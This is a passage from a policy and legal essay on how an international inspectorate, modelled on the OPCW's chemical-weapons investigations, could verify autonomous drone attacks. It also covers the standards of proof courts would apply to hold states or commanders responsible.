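The most serious challenge to the OPCW's work came from two of its own inspectors. On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus that government forces were besieging. The United States, France and Britain responded with missile strikes while the OPCW was still investigating, as Daily Sabah (2018) reports. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas. It had found two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed in an apartment with a hole in the ceiling.

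Two months later an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked. Henderson thought someone had more probably placed both cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Documents leaked later in 2019 showed that a second inspector, Brendan Whelan, had complained that an early draft report left out important evidence, including doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine poisoning.

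The OPCW replied in February 2020 that Henderson had not been a member of the mission, which he disputed, and that Whelan had never gone to Douma and had left before the mission did most of its analysis. Those points bear on how much the two men knew, but don't show that either was wrong. The better answer was the analyses by outside engineering and ballistics experts the mission had consulted, which supported the view that the cylinders had fallen from the air. In January 2023 the identification team, after considering whether someone had staged the scene, found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders and that 43 people had died.

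The later findings rest on more evidence than the dissenters had, and deserve more weight. But the OPCW would have lost less trust if it had published Henderson's assessment with its reasons for rejecting it. A drone inspectorate should expect similar disputes, because its experts would also have to infer how something happened from physical traces that could have more than one cause. The inspectorate could let investigators attach a signed dissent to the report.

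### Syria after Assad, and Ukraine

Syria's cooperation with the OPCW improved only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that its staff and the new authorities had found chemical weapons that Assad's government never declared, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports. Members had suspended them in 2021 over the attacks.

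By September the OPCW had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, commended Syria's cooperation, Ibrahim (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

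The discovery shows that a declaration can be far from the truth even with inspectors in the country. Assad's government had told the OPCW that it converted 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and used them up before joining the convention, which the inspectors could never verify. If the air force's files and officers have survived, the new access may also help establish who ordered the attacks, a question the identification team had to leave open.

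The OPCW has done less in Ukraine. It made technical assistance visits at Ukraine's request, and in November 2024 it reported that a grenade and soil from a front-line trench contained CS, a type of tear gas. Reports on two more visits in 2025 also identified CS. Police may use tear gas lawfully, but the convention bans it as a method of warfare, so its presence in a trench is strong evidence of a breach. The visits were not meant to establish who had used it, though the 2018 decision allows any member to ask for help identifying who carried out a chemical attack on its territory.

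### Where the comparison fails

Using sarin on a battlefield is always illegal, so inspectors who find it in a crater know that somebody broke the law, even if they don't yet know who. If states ban only certain autonomous attacks, finding a drone with recognition software would not prove a breach, because the same drone could be lawful when an operator picks the target and unlawful when the software does. Inspectors would have to establish who or what selected the target before they knew whether there was a breach.

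Chlorine and tear gas are a closer comparison to drones than sarin is because, like drones, they are legal for some purposes. The convention shows that states can ban one use of a legal item and still send inspectors to investigate that use. But chlorine injures people in ways that ordinary explosives do not and reacts with soil and other materials, whereas an autonomous drone leaves the same crater and wounds as a piloted one.

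Weapon software also has no declared stockpile. States could create an equivalent by giving an inspectorate a copy of each version they use, or only its hash, a digital fingerprint of the file. If a recovered program had the same hash as a registered one, the match would be more exact than anything in chemistry. But a match would be easy to avoid, because a programmer can change a file, and with it the hash, in seconds, whereas the makers of Syria's DF could not distil out the PF6. Armies that update their drones every few weeks would change the hash with each update, without meaning to hide anything.

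A software match could also mislead investigators, because anyone who captures a drone and can read its memory can copy the program. Making DF with hydrogen fluoride, by contrast, takes skill and something like a chemical plant, which narrows the list of suspects. Even a perfect match would show only which program was installed, not how the crew had set it, just as the PF6 showed where the DF came from but not who dropped the bomb.

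Refusal to cooperate would also hinder such an inspectorate more than it hinders the one for chemical weapons. Syria could keep the identification team out, but it could not stop wind from spreading the sarin or victims from taking samples to investigators abroad. If a drone's memory burns and the launching unit refuses to open its files, there may be no other trace of which mode the drone was in.

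### What an inspectorate could copy

The custody rules would transfer almost unchanged, and digital evidence is easier to share among laboratories than chemical samples, which are partly used up by each test. An examiner can make any number of identical copies of the data on a memory chip and send them to several laboratories at once. The inspectorate could include controls here as well, such as memory from a test drone whose mode it already knew. If a laboratory reported autonomous targeting in a test drone that had waited for an operator, the inspectorate would have reason to distrust that laboratory's other results.

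Building a network of such laboratories would take time. OPCW laboratories have to pass regular proficiency tests, but no comparable international test exists for deciding from a damaged drone whether software chose the target. States could start one without a treaty by asking laboratories to examine drones that a neutral team had flown and crashed in known modes. The tests would also measure error rates, which investigators now have to guess.

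Having separate teams establish what happened and who was responsible would also help. Governments that disagreed about who attacked Khan Shaykhun could still agree that the weapon was sarin, because accepting that finding did not commit them to blaming anyone. For drones, a first team could report on the weapon, its software and its operating mode, and a second on who launched it and under what orders. The two jobs would be harder to separate than they are for chemical weapons, since the launching unit's records are the best evidence for both.

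If such a body had existed in July 2026 and Ukraine had invited it to Zaporizhzhia, its inspectors would have recorded the serial number and position of every computer. That record would have established whether the code came from the drone that killed three people or from another one. Two laboratories could have checked independently whether the code steered the drone towards propane tanks without waiting for an operator. Readers would not have had to rely on Ukrainian officials for either point. But if the fatal drone kept no log, the inspectors would still have needed Russia's mission file to learn which target its crew had entered, and Russia would probably have refused to provide it.

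### Proposals and the Geneva decision

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a body of this kind in detail. States would keep a record of each engagement and give its hash to a treaty organisation. After a suspicious attack, the organisation could request the record and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. A state could deposit the hash without revealing anything about the weapon.

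This would fill the main gap in the Zaporizhzhia evidence if the attacker took part. A state could still record a false entry from the start, fail to record an attack or deny that the drone was its own. But if it had promised to deposit a hash for every attack, a missing hash would be a breach. Inspectors could establish that without seeing inside the drone, as long as they had good evidence of who had launched it.

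An inspectorate still has no political basis. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva pledged further talks to develop new rules on autonomous weapons within two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The agreement left open whether the rules would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as "no firm commitment". Until there is a binding rule, inspectors have no legal obligation to enforce, and a right of entry would achieve little if states could decline it.

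The Geneva talks also work by consensus, so any one government can block an inspectorate there, much as Russia's veto ended the joint mechanism. States that want one could write a separate treaty and make decisions by vote, as the OPCW's members did in 2018. Russia and the United States could then stay out, and inspectors would have no right of entry to examine their drones. A country under attack could still invite the inspectors in to examine the wreckage, as Ukraine did with the OPCW.

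## What must be proved to hold a state or a commander responsible?

Because there is no binding rule on autonomous weapons, a court hearing a case about a drone attack today has to apply the ordinary law of armed conflict. That law does not forbid software to choose a target. But whether a person or software chose the target affects whom prosecutors can accuse and what they must prove that person knew.

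### Judging the attack, whoever chose the target

In the Lieber Institute article on the Kargu-2 drone, Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, called the debate about whether an autonomous robot had killed somebody in Libya "misguided" from a humanitarian point of view. Nasu argued that what matters is whether the drones could operate within the law and whether people used them lawfully.

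The law already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and it requires commanders to take feasible precautions. Nasu thinks a commander can meet these duties before launch, for example by confining the drones to an area where nobody expects civilians to be. The lack of human supervision during the final dive would then make no legal difference. Many existing munitions also strike people without human supervision at that point.

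The same reasoning can count against an attacker. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering have legal protection, and the UN panel described drones hunting retreating troops. Software might detect that a soldier has dropped a rifle but could easily miss an internal injury. Nasu writes that using a weapon while knowing it cannot spare wounded or surrendering soldiers may amount to an order to give no quarter, that is, to refuse all surrenders. A prosecutor would have to prove that the commander sent the drones out to choose their own targets, but not which drone killed which soldier.

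The Rome Statute is the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, also notes that it almost always defines war crimes committed in attacks by what the attacker did, not by the result. Civilian deaths are therefore evidence of a crime but do not prove one.

Nasu is right that the law concerns the attack, but investigators will find it hard to judge an attack unless they know whether to examine what an operator saw or how the army tested its software.

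### A rule that would make machine selection the breach

The legal position would change if states adopted a treaty requiring human control. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed that states ensure that an accountable human selects the target every time a robotic weapon uses force. An army would breach that rule if its software selected and destroyed an enemy tank in an empty field, even if the attack harmed no civilians.

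Human Rights Watch has proposed a broader duty to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". This wording covers conduct rather than particular weapons, so it would still apply to weapons not yet invented. It would also be more open to legal dispute. Even if the Ukrainian account of Zaporizhzhia is right, Russia could say that its crew controlled the use of force by choosing the petrol station.

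A second reason to care who chose the target, even under existing law, is that a criminal court has to find a guilty person. GIGA (2026), a paper from a German research institute, describes accountability for autonomous weapons as spread among programmers, commanders and manufacturers. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who had argued that machines might follow the law better than people. It points out that armies mostly combine people and software rather than replacing people with software. A court may therefore have to examine several people who each made part of a decision.

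### When the state is responsible

It is usually easier to hold a state responsible than an individual. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that a state can be responsible if one of its agents violates any rule of the law of armed conflict. An accuser has to show that a breach occurred and that the conduct is attributable to the state.

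The second part, attribution, does not depend on who or what chose the target. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) bases it on Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which covers organs of the state, such as its army. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its control. If an army launches a drone, Article 4 is enough, without proof that the state controlled the drone in flight. In Libya, Article 8 might have mattered if local fighters had launched Turkish drones under Turkish direction.

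The first part is harder because, as Bo and colleagues write, it is unsettled when an unintended harmful incident amounts to a breach. A soldier who takes every feasible precaution and still makes a reasonable mistake has not necessarily broken the law, and an army could say the same about well-tested software. To deal with such cases, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would hold the state responsible for serious violations without proof of a crime.

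### What a commander must have known

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must normally prove intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Massingham and McKenzie describe this second form as knowing that the result was "virtually certain". Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not normally enough.

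A commander's responsibility can depend on where the commander sends a drone, even if its software and error rate stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software mistakes three buses in every 100 for army trucks, the commander knows this, and there are no real trucks in the area. If ten buses pass, the chance that the drone will attack at least one is about 26 per cent, assuming that each mistake is independent of the others. The commander has then taken a serious risk. If 200 pass, the chance is more than 99 per cent, and a prosecutor could argue that the commander was virtually certain that the drone would hit a bus.

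Other courts have accepted less than virtual certainty. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, notes that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, but dismisses the warnings and sends it into a city, where it destroys a school. The general could be guilty under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach, but a conviction would be much less certain at the International Criminal Court.

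Soldiers in a regular army, unlike the men convicted over flight 17, may lawfully attack military targets, so a prosecutor usually has to prove that they did not simply make a mistake.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility in Article 28, military commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their control if they knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime. A drone is not a subordinate, and it cannot commit a crime because it cannot form criminal intent. Coco concludes that commanders can still be responsible for how their human subordinates use such weapons. If a crew deliberately sent drones to hunt civilians and the commander ignored it, the crew members would be the subordinates who committed the crime.

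The "should have known" standard also requires that the commander had some warning. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a weapon working at machine speed may give a commander no information before the harm occurs. This argument is strongest for the first mistake, because after the software has hit one bus, the commander has a reason to check whether it will hit another.

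That also gives the commander a reason not to investigate. Jonathan Kwik models what happens when the user of an autonomous weapon learns of an earlier incident and must decide whether to investigate, and finds a perverse incentive, since users who don't investigate stay ignorant and are harder to convict. Outside investigators could reduce this incentive. If they sent the army a report showing that its software confused buses with trucks, and could prove that the commander had read it, the commander could no longer claim ignorance after the next attack.

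Records made before the launch could also help show what a commander knew. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients set out their wishes for future medical care. Commanders would study a weapon in trials and simulations, then write down what it is allowed to do. After an incident, investigators could review the directive, which would be better evidence of the commander's knowledge than the drone's log. However, commanders who expected an investigation might write the directive to protect themselves.

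### One bus, three standards of proof

Suppose a drone hits a moving bus in a town near the front and kills nine civilians. No soldiers are nearby. Markings and a radar track establish which army launched the drone. The army says an operator mistook the bus for a military truck.

Examiners recover a readable target classifier, the part of the software that sorts objects in the camera's view by type. It recognises four kinds of military vehicle, and in replays it labels this model of bus an army truck in about a third of the pictures. The drone had a radio link, but no flight log, settings or video survive.

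The bus was moving, so the weapon was probably not aimed at fixed coordinates. That leaves three possible explanations: an operator chose the bus, by mistake or on purpose; the software chose it; or an operator marked a real truck and the lock-on software then switched to the bus.

Human rights inquiries usually ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" an allegation, as the OPCW's team did in Syria. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, has no single fixed standard of proof. Amanda Bills describes its approach as flexible but bounded by institutional constraints and political sensitivities. The Court requires more certainty for graver charges. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person is guilty.

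| Possible finding | Human rights inquiry | International Court of Justice | Criminal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software could mistake this bus for a truck | Yes | Yes, if the tests are sound | Yes, if the tests are sound |
| The software chose the bus | Doubtful | No | No |
| The army broke existing law | Probably | Perhaps, if every explanation involves a breach | Not its task |
| A particular commander is guilty | Cannot convict | Not its task | No |

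The inquiry should report that either the software or an operator may have chosen the bus. The classifier would give the same results in the replays in both cases, and the army's account is plausible. A careful person could therefore have reasonable grounds to suspect either, but not reasonable grounds to believe that the software made the choice. The inquiry would have stronger grounds for finding that the army had failed to take proper precautions.

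The International Court of Justice might find the state in breach without deciding who or what chose the bus. If the operator had a clear picture and plenty of time, mistaking a bus for a truck may be a breach. Releasing software that confuses the two a third of the time may also be a breach, whether the software picks the target or only follows one picked by the operator. If every plausible explanation leads to a breach, the judges don't have to choose among them. But if the army could show that the operator's mistake was reasonable, the case would depend on whether the operator chose the bus at all.

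In a criminal court, uncertainty about who or what chose the bus could protect everyone from conviction. A commander on trial for releasing faulty software could say that an operator might have chosen the bus, and an operator on trial could blame the software. In each trial the prosecutor would have to rule out the other explanation, which cannot be done with the classifier alone. The classifier also contains no information about who launched the drone or what they knew.

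### When the accused holds the evidence

The missing settings and video may still exist in the army's files. The leading case on this problem is *Corfu Channel* (International Court of Justice, 1949). On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the Royal Navy had swept. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines there.

Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's help. Its witness said he saw mines being loaded onto two ships in a Yugoslav port, and that the ships left around 18 October and returned after the explosions. The Court held that this did not prove where the mines had gone. A charge this serious required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

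Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself make it responsible or shift the burden of proof. But such control often prevents the victim from getting direct evidence, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

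The circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the minelaying was strong. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. The Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast. After the mines were found, Albania protested about the British minesweeping but not about the mines, and it held no inquiry. The Court concluded that Albania had known about the minelaying and was responsible for failing to warn ships.

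A victim of a drone attack could argue that an army has similar exclusive control over its mission files. The Court was discussing control of territory, so judges would have to extend its reasoning, but the victim faces the same difficulty. Judges might also go further, as the European Court of Human Rights did in the flight 17 case when it drew inferences from limited access.

These inferences would help less in showing how the target was chosen than in showing who was responsible for the attack. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania's behaviour was hard to explain unless it knew about the mines. An army that refuses to release its files on the bus may be hiding that the software chose the bus or that an operator hit it on purpose, but it may also be protecting a radio frequency. Britain refused to produce certain naval orders in the same case on grounds of secrecy, and the Court did not hold the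 refusal against it.

Altmann suggests looking for more specific circumstantial evidence, such as reactions too fast for a human, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. If 40 drones had each turned to follow a different moving vehicle and the unit had only five operators, a court could reasonably infer that software controlled much of what the drones did. Kallenborn cautions that many drones could also fly at once on preprogrammed routes, so the important evidence would be that the drones changed course in response to moving vehicles.

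### Presuming a breach

A treaty could reverse the burden of proof, so that inspectors would presume a breach if a state could not show that a human had chosen the target. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme of hashed records would provide the necessary evidence. The operator's console would record the time of the order and the weapon would record the time of the shot, each in a "glass box", a recording device whose design is public. An order recorded after the shot could not have caused it. A state could use its records to refute a false accusation, but the proposal does not specify what would follow if the state produced none.

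A presumption would give states a strong reason to keep good records, because losing them would no longer help their case. It would also put the burden of proof on the side that can most easily find out what happened. There are serious objections, though.

Secrecy is one obstacle, because a full record would show what the army's cameras can see and how its crews work. Altmann proposes delaying disclosure until the information no longer matters to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. That delay would protect a planned operation but not a sensor that the army expects to use for ten years. Letting a few inspectors view the record without copying it would reduce the risk, if the state trusted them.

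Armies also lose records innocently. Shelling destroys control stations, and expendable drones destroy their onboard records when they hit. If the drones had to send their records back before impact, jamming could block the transmission even when an operator had already chosen the target. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for expendable drones need more work and that nobody has systematically studied how states might cheat.

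Lost records would make false accusations more damaging. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks in which people choose the targets and 20 in which software does. It innocently loses the records of 5 per cent of the attacks in which people chose, and has no record of a human choice for any of the other 20. If inspectors asked about every attack and presumed a breach wherever there was no record of a human choice, they would presume 70 breaches and be wrong about 50 of them.

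Now suppose inspectors may ask for a record only when they have independent evidence of machine selection, and that they find such evidence after half of the autonomous attacks but only 2 per cent of the others. They would presume about 11 breaches, of which one would be wrong. The presumption would be much fairer if the accuser first had to produce some evidence, as Gubrud and Altmann's scheme requires. The calculation assumes that such evidence and lost records are unrelated. Heavy jamming could cause both, which would increase the number of errors.

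Fairness is also a reason to apply the presumption only to states. A state could have to pay compensation because it lost a record, but no commander should go to prison for that reason, since a commander may have had no say in how the army stored its files. The Rome Statute also gives every accused person the right not to have the burden of proof reversed.

A more modest rule would treat a missing record, like a missing hash, as a breach in itself, without presuming anything about who or what chose the target. Inspectors would then state only what they knew. But the penalty would have to be heavy, or a state that had let software choose a bus as a target would be better off losing the record than handing it over.
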